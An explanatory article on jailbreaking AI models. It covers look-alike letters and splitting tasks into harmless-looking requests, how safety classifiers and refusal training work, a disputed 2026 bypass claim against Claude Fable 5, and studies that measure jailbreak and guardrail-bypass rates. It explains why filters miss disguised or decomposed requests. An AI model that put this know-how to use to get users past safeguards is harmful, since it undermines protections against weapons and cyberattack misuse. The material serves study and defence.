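# Jailbreaks by look-alike letters and by many small requests, and why they are hard to patch

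## How the safety filters of AI models work

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini take in and produce text. Their developers want them to answer nearly everything but hold back on a few subjects where an answer could do great damage, above all biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Some jailbreaks take experts weeks of work, but two of the best-known kinds are easy to describe. A user can replace letters in a forbidden word with look-alikes from another alphabet, such as Cyrillic, so that a person can still read the word but the computer receives different characters. A user can also split a forbidden task into small requests that each look harmless, then put the answers together elsewhere. Developers know both methods well but still struggle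 to block them, and much of the difficulty comes from how the safeguards are built.

### The path of a request

A request for a chatbot to check a login page's code for security flaws is dual use, meaning it can serve harmless or harmful ends. The answer could help the page's owner fix the flaws or help an intruder exploit them.

Text reaches the company's servers as a row of numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives each character a number called its code point. The Latin letter a is number 97, while the Cyrillic letter а, which looks the same on a screen, is number 1072. A program then splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare or misspelt word is split into several, so swapping one letter can change how a word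 is split. The model works only with these tokens. For each one, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to work out what to write next.

Before the model answers, a safety classifier may check the request. This separate, usually smaller AI system checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. One type is itself a language model, trained or instructed to sort text into harmless and harmful. A cheaper type, the activation probe, computes a score from the activations the main model has already produced, rather than from the text itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed such probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version multiplies each token's activations by learned weights and averages the results over the whole prompt. The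 best probes matched the accuracy of language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Then the main model writes its answer, and a classifier may read that too as it is being written. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic built to guard against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its classifier checks the prompt and then the answer, in batches of tokens, so it can stop a reply partway through. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September 2026, describes a variant for higher-risk uses. If the model's activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the service pauses the reply while a second system checks it, then either resumes or blocks it.

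Both companies arrange their classifiers in two stages, mainly to save money. A cheap first stage screens all the traffic and passes anything doubtful to a slower, more accurate second stage. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about a tenth of the traffic reached the second stage. The first stage can be oversensitive, because a false alarm there uses some computing time but the user never notices it.

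### Refusals and blocks

The main model may also refuse harmful requests itself, which it learns to do through refusal training on many examples of requests and suitable answers. Choosing only between answering and refusing works poorly for dual-use subjects, since a general explanation of a security flaw may be harmless even when detailed instructions for exploiting it are not. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore moved to what it calls safe-completions, a form of training that rewards answers for being as helpful as the safety rules permit and puts less weight on guessing the user's intent.

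A refusal and a block can look much the same to the user, but they are produced differently. The main model writes a refusal as ordinary text, through the same computation as every other answer, so a prompt that changes how the model interprets the situation can also change whether it refuses. A block comes from a classifier outside the main model, and it can happen even if the main model would have answered or had already begun to. The labels do not always distinguish the two. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for software developers, the service returns the stop reason "refusal" when a classifier has stepped in. With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a block need not end the conversation. Anthropic said at the launch that an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer the flagged requests instead, and that users would get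 a notice each time.

The two layers also differ in strength. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded in a test of a model relying only on its training. Adding the first generation of classifiers reduced that to 4.4%. Refusal training has improved since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That comparison somewhat favors the newer model, because OpenAI's testers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. It also excludes the classifiers, which OpenAI switched off to measure the model alone.

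So a claim that someone has "jailbroken" a model should specify which layer failed. Getting past the refusal training of a model on its own is easier than getting an answer out of the full service. Companies try to keep the layers from failing together. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, so one trick is less likely to defeat both.

### What a filter remembers

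A stateless filter evaluates each request alone, while a stateful filter also uses earlier requests. As a harmless example, suppose someone asks in one chat how long to bake a sponge cake, in another how to make icing, and in a third where to buy candles. A stateful filter could infer from the three questions that there will be a birthday party, whereas a stateless filter would process them as unrelated.

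A classifier that reads a whole conversation has some memory, but loses it when the user opens a new chat. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines a stateful defence more ambitiously, as one that reasons over a store of a user's past queries and the model's responses, and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. Such a defence needs to link this history to a stable account or other identifier, so an attacker can try to escape it by switching accounts.

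The large services now do some monitoring across requests. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. Accounts that cross certain risk thresholds get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one, after which OpenAI may restrict or ban them. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including business customers' data, partly to find attacks that span many requests. This retention reduces privacy in a way that a stateless filter, which keeps no record of earlier requests, does not. Most of this review also happens after the user already has the answers.

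### Where to set the threshold

A classifier gives each request a score, and the service blocks the request if the score reaches a chosen threshold. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, which are called false positives, and raising it has the opposite effect.

Because harmful requests are rare, a classifier with a low false positive rate can still block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests and 0.01% of them are harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A classifier with a false positive rate of 1% would block about 100,000 of the harmless requests. Even if it caught every harmful request, about 99 of every 100 requests it blocked would be harmless.

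In general, let π be the share of requests that are harmful, R the share of those that the classifier catches, and F its false positive rate. The share of blocked requests that really are harmful, called precision, is then:

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When π is tiny, the false positive rate F mostly determines what share of flagged requests are harmful. The table shows how that share changes as only F changes, for the same 10 million requests and a hypothetical classifier that catches all 1,000 harmful ones.

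| False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.38% | about 38,000 | 2.6% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 17% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 50% |

The two middle rates are close to real ones. Anthropic's first weapons classifiers refused 0.38% of harmless queries, and the 2026 version refused 0.05% in a month of traffic on one of the company's models. Even at 0.05%, the filter in this example would block five harmless queries for every harmful one it caught.

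People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor language models, accounts for it by scoring each monitor as if 8% of cases were malicious, and finds none with few enough misses and false alarms for real use. At that base rate, the classifier with a 1% false positive rate would face 800,000 harmful requests and wrongly block 92,000 harmless ones, so nearly nine in ten of its blocks would be correct. But the 8% comes from studies of malicious queries in general. Serious attempts to build a weapon are presumably far rarer, so the first calculation suits them better.

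Developers weigh some errors more heavily than others when they set a filter's threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question counted two-fifths as much. With the threshold set this way, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the classifier, wrongly flagged 0.3% of short ordinary prompts but 14% of short harmless security questions, the kind a student or a defender might ask. It still missed about 9% of plain attack requests and 21% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. One probe design missed only 4% of the rewritten attacks, but it also flagged 44% of very long, ordinary coding prompts, which would make it useless in a real service.

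The request about the login page is one of these difficult cases because its wording does not show who owns the page. Anthropic handles such cases by deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless, a "safety margin" that it made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, Anthropic said, based on early data, that the model's safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts whole sessions and covers several subjects, so it is not directly comparable to the 0.05%, but it gives an idea of how much broad coverage disrupts use.

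### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a jailbreak narrow if it unblocks only one specific behaviour, and universal if it unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. It calls a jailbreak minor if it only reaches into the safety margin, where the classifier should block requests under its own settings even though the answers are very unlikely to do harm.

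"Universal" has a more limited meaning in research than in everyday speech. Cunningham and colleagues use it for a strategy that consistently works on most of the target questions in one domain. Their testers had to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons, and an answer counted if it met at least half as many marking criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. A technique could pass that test and still be useless for writing malicious software.

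A jailbreak's breadth matters because causing serious harm usually takes many steps. OpenAI's threat model for biology assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with one problem after another, and the company worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer. With a narrow jailbreak, the attacker has to find a new trick at each step, and each failed attempt could draw attention to the account. A universal jailbreak removes the need for new tricks. Breadth matters less when a single answer is dangerous by itself, such as a working method of attack on widely used software. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks therefore lets assessors raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if one of its outputs is severe enough.

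### Why a jailbreak is not an ordinary bug

An ordinary software flaw is in a specific place in the code. For example, a programmer might forget to check a password's length before the program stores it. Someone can add the check and send out an update, which stops that attack on every machine that installs it and leaves the rest of the program working as before.

A classifier has no single line of code that causes its wrong verdicts. It uses the same large set of learned numbers to produce both right and wrong ones. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting values, and got probes with noticeably different error rates. The worse probes had learned a slightly different boundary between harmless and harmful, without any programming error.

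Repairing a classifier therefore means moving that boundary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such change, meant to stop the model from turning away so many harmless questions. Over several weeks the staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what it should block and allow. They consulted experts, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still reacted to dangerous material. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. A developer who wants to close a jailbreak can use the same steps to make the classifier stricter, at the risk of also blocking harmless requests that resemble the attack.

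Programmers can directly correct the parts of a service that are ordinary code, such as a step that converts look-alike letters to a standard form before the classifier reads them. For the learned parts, a developer can confirm that a known attack now fails, but then has to search for related attacks. OpenAI did both with GPT-6 Astra. The old cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark, but a search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got the model to help with writing exploits. OpenAI added countermeasures for those, and says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

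## The claimed bypass of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and attempts to measure such claims

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. A day later, a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have bypassed its safeguards, partly by using look-alike letters and requests split into smaller ones. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. The two sides have not published enough evidence to settle who was right. Researchers have since tested Fable 5 and its competitors with many thousands of prompts, which gives a better idea of how often such methods work.

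### How Anthropic launched the model

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic lifted some safeguards for Mythos 5 and, in collaboration with the US government, offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Everyone else got Fable 5, so a jailbreak of it could give an ordinary customer abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for that small group.

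The classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. Axios reported that Opus 4.8, which takes over when a classifier flags a request, lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, so it should be of limited use to an attacker even when it answers. Someone whose harmless question is flagged gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic has since made a newer model, Opus 5, the fallback for biology.

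Before the launch, Anthropic's staff and outsiders in a bug bounty program, which pays people for reporting flaws, tried to break the safeguards. Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. That result does not show how many narrow jailbreaks the testers found.

### Pliny's claim and Anthropic's reply

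On June 10, a person known for jailbreaking AI models under the name Pliny the Liberator announced on X that Fable 5 was "liberated". Pliny reported using a mix of methods, including Cyrillic and other look-alike characters, and said the most effective was perhaps decomposition, which splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests. Pliny said the bypass took many attempts by several AI agents. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and published several screenshots in support. Pliny also released what was allegedly Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

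An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that none of this demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. The company had examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the others contained only general information available in public sources. In Anthropic's view, Pliny had got the model to continue despite its refusals, which is possible with nearly all large language models and does not disable the separate classifiers. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

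Pliny's claim is separate from the export controls on Fable 5 and from a bypass that Amazon reported. Anthropic (2026) said that bypass involved only routine defensive security work.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic is right about the separate classifiers, but this does not answer everything Pliny claimed. Look-alike letters and decomposition can work against a classifier as well as against the main model. A classifier may fail to recognise a word in unusual characters, and no single request in a well-made decomposition contains anything for it to recognise. Finding out whether that happened here would require the service's records of which requests the classifiers scored, which they blocked and which model answered, and only Anthropic has those records.

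The records would also show where the disputed answers came from. A screenshot does not prove which model wrote the text in it, and the launch design makes this harder to tell, because a chat that starts with Fable 5 can contain answers from Opus 4.8. Such answers would fit Anthropic's statement that some outputs came from elsewhere. Pliny's own agents could also have written some of the text. Anthropic's published reply does not identify the source.

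Answers on some of the subjects are weak evidence that the classifiers were bypassed. Anthropic did not list psychological manipulation among the areas they cover, so an answer about it shows at most a failure of refusal training. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, describes this uneven protection as common. Companies have put most of their effort into a subset of dangerous requests, and the speaker estimates that a jailbreak for some of the others takes about ten minutes. A model can therefore do well in its developer's safety report and still be the subject of embarrassing screenshots soon after release.

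Anthropic's argument that the information was public is harder to assess. The relevant measure is uplift, the help an attacker gets beyond what existing tools and sources already give. An expert would need the complete answers to judge it, and publishing those could itself do harm. Decomposition makes uplift even harder to judge, because each answer in a split task is supposed to look harmless and may well be in a textbook, while the uplift comes from selecting the right pieces and putting them together. If the screenshots showed single pieces, finding each one in public sources would not rule out uplift from the whole.

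Readers also cannot estimate from the post how reliable the methods are, because Pliny published successes without a count of failures. Pliny used several methods together, so readers cannot tell how much the Cyrillic letters contributed, if anything.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak gets past the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something like bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. Its later post on jailbreak severity defines jailbreaks more broadly, as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". Under that definition, a bypass that yields only harmless information could still be a minor jailbreak.

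A severity scale would help here, since both sides could then argue about a rating instead of a yes or no. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed one. The scale grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives the attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. At present, though, the grade mostly comes from the company whose product is in question. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, writes that AI labs listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers before release.

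### A test with 7,826 harmful requests

A repeatable test needs a fixed set of requests, a fixed procedure and a record of the failures. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes such a test of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. Franco heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The test used 7,826 "harmful intents", each a short statement of something a model should not help with, in ten categories ranging from hate speech to cybersecurity and child safety. An uncensored AI model wrote or rewrote the prompts for the more elaborate attacks without guidance from a human expert.

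A fast scoring model flagged apparent successes, and five judge models from five different companies then evaluated each flagged answer. Franco counted an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five classified the answer as harmful. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts counted as jailbreaks.

| Attack family | What the attacker does | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
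|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | Writes several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and develops the rest for up to three rounds | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | Reads each refusal and rewrites the prompt, up to 12 times | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion (PAP) | Rewrites the request once, for example with an appeal to authority | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
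| Fixed templates (H4RM3L) | Applies a ready-made disguise, such as an encoding or a role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The figures for repeated rewriting cover only some of the harm categories because a software fault stopped the Fable 5 run midway and the Opus 4.8 run was also incomplete.

The fixed templates come closest to the two methods Pliny named. One is a character cipher, which, like look-alike letters, changes the characters but leaves the meaning recoverable. Look-alike letters themselves are not on the list. Another template, payload-splitting, cuts a request into fragments but puts them all into one prompt, so the model receives the complete harmful request. Decomposition differs because the attacker combines the pieces and the model never receives the whole task. The low rates are therefore good evidence that simple disguises rarely work on these models, but they are not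 evidence about decomposition.

The gap between the templates and tree search is also somewhat smaller than it appears in the table, because the two methods count attempts differently. One tree search attempt is an entire search for one intent and can involve many prompts, whereas each template prompt counts as an attempt, and every intent got six. The templates produced 80 confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 17 of Fable 5. Even if each was for a different intent, the templates would have worked for about 1% of intents against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5. Tree search still did far better, at 8.5% and 5%.

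Pliny's many attempts by several agents sound more like tree search than a fixed template. An attacker using tree search can adapt after a refusal by trying a different framing, but about half of the tree-search successes against Fable 5 came in the first round. Franco concludes that these models are more vulnerable to a change of context, such as a claim to be doing authorised security work, than to a change in how the words are written. The test did not combine the two kinds of change, as Pliny says the agents did.

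### Refusals, silence and classifiers

The results vary widely by subject. In cybersecurity, tree search and persuasion together succeeded in 9.24% of attempts against Opus 4.8 but only 0.28% against Fable 5. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation, where 21.7% of attempts succeeded, and Anthropic listed no classifier for that subject at launch. One would expect this pattern if Fable 5's classifiers protected the areas they cover and left the rest to refusal training. The results do not prove this, because Franco did not set out to test the layers separately and notes that the study does not model the filters and monitoring of a full production service.

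Opus 4.8 also returned text more often, in 91.0% of the attempts with tree search and persuasion, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 56.1% for Fable 5. An empty reply can never count as harmful. Among attempts that did get a reply, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, so most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under that attack disappears. Franco interprets the empty replies as the model declining to engage, but some could also be blocks by a classifier, which would look the same in this data.

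Whether to leave out the empty replies depends on the purpose. The rates in the table are the better guide to risk, because an attacker who gets no answer has failed, whatever the reason. But a model could get an excellent score by refusing everything, and the test contained no harmless requests, so it cannot show how often ordinary users would also have received empty replies from Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index meant to measure both whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it answers harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

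Unanswered attempts do not explain the differences under persuasion. Among answered attempts, persuasion succeeded 0.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 9.5% against the newer Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 faced a different and more recent attacker model, so the size of the increase is uncertain, and Franco defends only the claim that the rate rose. Test results for one version of a model are evidently a poor guide to results for the next, because Fable 5.1 did worse under persuasion but better on child safety, where the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

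### What counts as a success

All these percentages depend on the judges. Early jailbreak research often counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that this made many jailbreaks look more effective than they were, because a model can agree to help and then write something vague or wrong. Their StrongREJECT benchmark gives a refusal no points and grades every other reply on how specific and convincing it is. They also found that some jailbreaks made the model less capable, so an attacker who got past the refusal received a worse answer.

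Looking only for refusals can also lead to the opposite mistake of missing a successful jailbreak. Franco found that in roughly a fifth of a small sample of confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1, the model opened with a refusal or a disclaimer and then supplied the requested material anyway, for instance as a list of tactics "to recognise". A program that checked only the first sentence would have scored these responses as safe.

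Because Franco kept every judge's verdict, it is possible to see what a different rule would have done to the same answers. These are the success rates for tree search and persuasion together:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
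| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, but the order of the other two depends on the rule, and the rate for Opus 4.8 varies more than sevenfold. Much of the drop in the last row is due to one judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rated only 20% of the flagged answers harmful. The other four judges each rated between 58% and 67% of them harmful. No human has checked the verdicts on a large scale.

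Even the strictest of these rules differs from the one Anthropic applied to Pliny's examples. The judges assessed whether an answer was harmful, while Anthropic asked whether it added anything to public sources. An answer judged harmful can easily contain nothing that isn't already public.

### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI instead estimates what an attacker would have to spend. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) breaks known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, such as fictional framings, false claims of authority and ways of encoding text. Seventeen of them, including look-alike letters, transform the text or turn it into another medium. The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 random ones, plus 500 that an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) had put together by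 hand.

The requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers first tried every combination on eight requests per domain. They tried those that worked on at least half on 24 new requests, and then tried those that again worked on at least half on the full set. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

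| Model tested in July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs, from FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are statistical lower bounds. A random sample can contain no working combinations even when some exist. If 0.3% of all combinations worked against a model, a sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. The true cost could be anything above the bound, and there may be no working combination at all. The dollar figures also assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

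This result does not contradict the 620 confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5 in the Italian study, because the two studies measured different things. The Italian study counted every success, on subjects that went far beyond weapons and hacking. Timm and colleagues looked for one technique that works repeatedly in the areas developers guard most closely. Anthropic's statement that 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak is compatible with both results.

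The leaderboard covers only part of what Pliny described. Each attack consisted of one message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, so the test did not include decomposition across separate chats. The researchers also left out methods that adapt to the target's replies because these cost too much to run at this scale, though they acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the strongest models. They allowed at most one transformation per attack, because combining several tends to make the prompt unreadable to the model. An attacker who combines disguises may therefore confuse the main model as well as the filter. The published report does not give a separate success rate for look-alike letters.

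The judging was deliberately strict. Three automated evaluators scored how far an answer complied, whether it was relevant and how much of the expected harmful content it contained, and an answer had to pass all three to count as a jailbreak. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the evaluators wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of the real ones. In biology they missed about a third. If those misses were spread evenly, a technique that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The leaderboard may therefore undercount universal jailbreaks, particularly in biology. Timm and colleagues say this does not change the comparison between models.

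They did not check whether the answers were accurate or gave real uplift. Many may have been useless, since StrongREJECT found that jailbreaks can make a model less capable. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so developers can no longer rely on it as protection.

### Newer models and repeated attempts

More recent tests show the same wide spread between companies. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (November 2026) that this Chinese model gave harmful help on only 0.3% of direct requests. When the researchers started the model's answer for it, using the same short text each time, the share rose to as much as 99.4%. They did not need to disguise or split the requests. According to the speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, FAR.AI's testers took around 30 minutes to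 jailbreak some providers' models and around five hours to jailbreak others.

The security company Gray Swan measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. These are low rates for one attempt, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

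1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% success rate would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 attempts, and one with a 5.7% rate in about 12. Real attempts are not independent, because a request that has failed ten times will probably fail again for the same reason. A company can also suspend an account that keeps triggering its filters. Still, a group of agents that tries many variations can succeed against a model that blocks nearly all of them, so a screenshot of one success and a low measured success rate can both be genuine.

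## Look-alike letters tested against six guardrail systems

Pliny combined several methods, but researchers have tested look-alike letters and other character changes in isolation, mostly in 2025 and on filters and models that are now old. The same kinds of change got past some classifiers most of the time and had almost no effect on another.

### What swapping one letter changes

Look-alike characters are also called homoglyphs. Di Cristofaro (2025), in *Data interference*, studied how they distort word counts in linguistics. Programmers usually write code points in base 16, so the Latin a is U+0061 and the Cyrillic а is U+0430. Nearly all websites store text in the UTF-8 format, which uses one to four bytes per character. The Latin a takes one byte and the Cyrillic а takes two, so "apple" takes five bytes and "аpple" with a Cyrillic first letter takes six, although they look the same to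 a reader.

Criminals have long used look-alike letters in web addresses to send people to fake copies of sites they trust. They now also borrow techniques from AI research. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a large phishing campaign that used invisible Unicode characters, which research on attacking AI models had popularized.

The swap affects a language model through its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A common type starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text. "Apple" is frequent enough to become one token, but hardly anyone writes a Cyrillic а followed by "pple", so that spelling stays in several shorter pieces. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes how disguised text in general breaks into many more and shorter tokens than normal writing. Another type of tokeniser, WordPiece, replaces a word it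 cannot build from its vocabulary with a single token that means "unknown", so a classifier that uses it can only go by the surrounding words.

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much this matters in a filter for an image generator. They took three sexual or vulgar words, replaced one letter in each with 31 look-alikes in turn, and put every altered word into ten prompts. Twenty of the look-alikes turned the word into the "unknown" token, and these changed the classifier's verdict from unsafe to safe in 63.3% of cases. The other eleven did so in only 6.4%. All 31 resemble the original letter to a human reader, so the resemblance alone does not defeat the filter.

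The type of tokeniser also matters when an attacker adds letters to words. In *The TokenBreak Attack*, Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) used this method to get past classifiers with the two types of tokeniser described above, but it failed on classifiers with a third type, Unigram.

### Why the model may still understand

The main model also receives "аpple" in unusual pieces, but it can often work out the word from context and from its training on far more text, including misspellings and mixed alphabets. In a request for an аpple pie recipe, for example, the words "pie" and "recipe" make the missing word easy to infer. A small classifier is trained on a limited set of prompts to sort them into harmful and harmless, and that set may not include such spellings. The bypass works when the classifier fails to recognise a word that the main model can reconstruct.

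The gap is hard to close because of a problem that *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) calls "resource asymmetry". A classifier that checks every request has to use much less computation than the model it protects, or the company could use the classifier as the main model. An attacker can therefore look for disguises that take more computation to undo than the classifier has available.

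A developer can use a large language model as the classifier, but users then have to wait. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of checking requests. The language-model judges, which included GPT-6 Astra, took 4 to 24 seconds per decision. A specialised system called JEV, which returns only probabilities rather than text, took 0.7 seconds.

An activation probe should be less affected by the gap, because it uses the main model's own activations. If the main model has recognised the disguised word, those activations should contain some trace of it. The probe can still miss the word if it hasn't learned to detect that trace.

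### When the disguise fails

Look-alike letters stop working if the classifier has learned the pattern. They can also make an attack easier to catch, since few ordinary prompts contain a word that mixes two alphabets. In 2024, the security company Mindgard saw a similar effect with invisible characters. Its *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* reports that inserting them raised a Microsoft filter's detection rate by about 12%, while four other kinds of change greatly reduced it.

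The method also fails if the main model cannot read the result. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes an attempt to write problems that people can read but chatbots cannot. Popular models read many look-alikes as the original characters but did not recognise others, including one for the digit 7. An attacker, by contrast, needs text that the main model can read but the classifier cannot. Changing more letters makes the text harder for both to read.

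Li, Wang and Wang measured both steps in image systems. With one filter, 75% of their altered prompts got through. The share that then produced an unsafe image on the first try was 43%, 25% or 19%, depending on the image generator. Their full attack also changed the wording, so these figures don't isolate the effect of look-alike letters, but they show that many prompts can pass a filter and still fail to produce an unsafe image.

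Look-alike letters can hide a word from the classifier, but the main model may still understand the request and refuse it. If its refusal training doesn't cover the unusual spelling, it may comply instead.

### The test of six guardrails

The best-known test of character changes is *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (2025), by Hackett, Birch and colleagues at Lancaster University and Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI. "Guardrail" is the industry's name for a filter around a model, and all six guardrails tested were classifiers that read the prompt. Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Vijil made one each, and the other two were versions of Protect AI's guardrail.

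These classifiers look for jailbreaks and for prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to follow instructions that its developer or user did not intend, for example by hiding them in a web page the model will read. The six systems therefore look for signs of manipulation, whereas Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 look for dangerous subjects, so a disguise that works against one kind of classifier may not work against the other.

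The researchers used 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks and altered each in 12 ways. Some changes are visible, such as replacing letters with numbers, adding accents or turning the text upside down. Others hide text in characters that a screen does not display. An attempt counted as a success if the classifier labelled the altered prompt as harmless.

Under that definition, the success rates include prompts that the classifier would have missed even without the changes. The table therefore compares the share of attacks each system missed before and after the changes, averaged over all kinds of change.

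| System | Injections missed, unaltered | Injections missed, altered | Jailbreaks missed, unaltered | Jailbreaks missed, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 1% | 88% | 0% | 92% |
| Protect AI v1 | 62% | 77% | 1% | 51% |
| Azure Prompt Shield (Microsoft) | 41% | 72% | 10% | 60% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 0.2% | 70% | 0% | 73% |
| NeMo Guard (Nvidia) | not tested | not tested | 13% | 73% |
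| Protect AI v2 | 16% | 20% | not tested | not tested |

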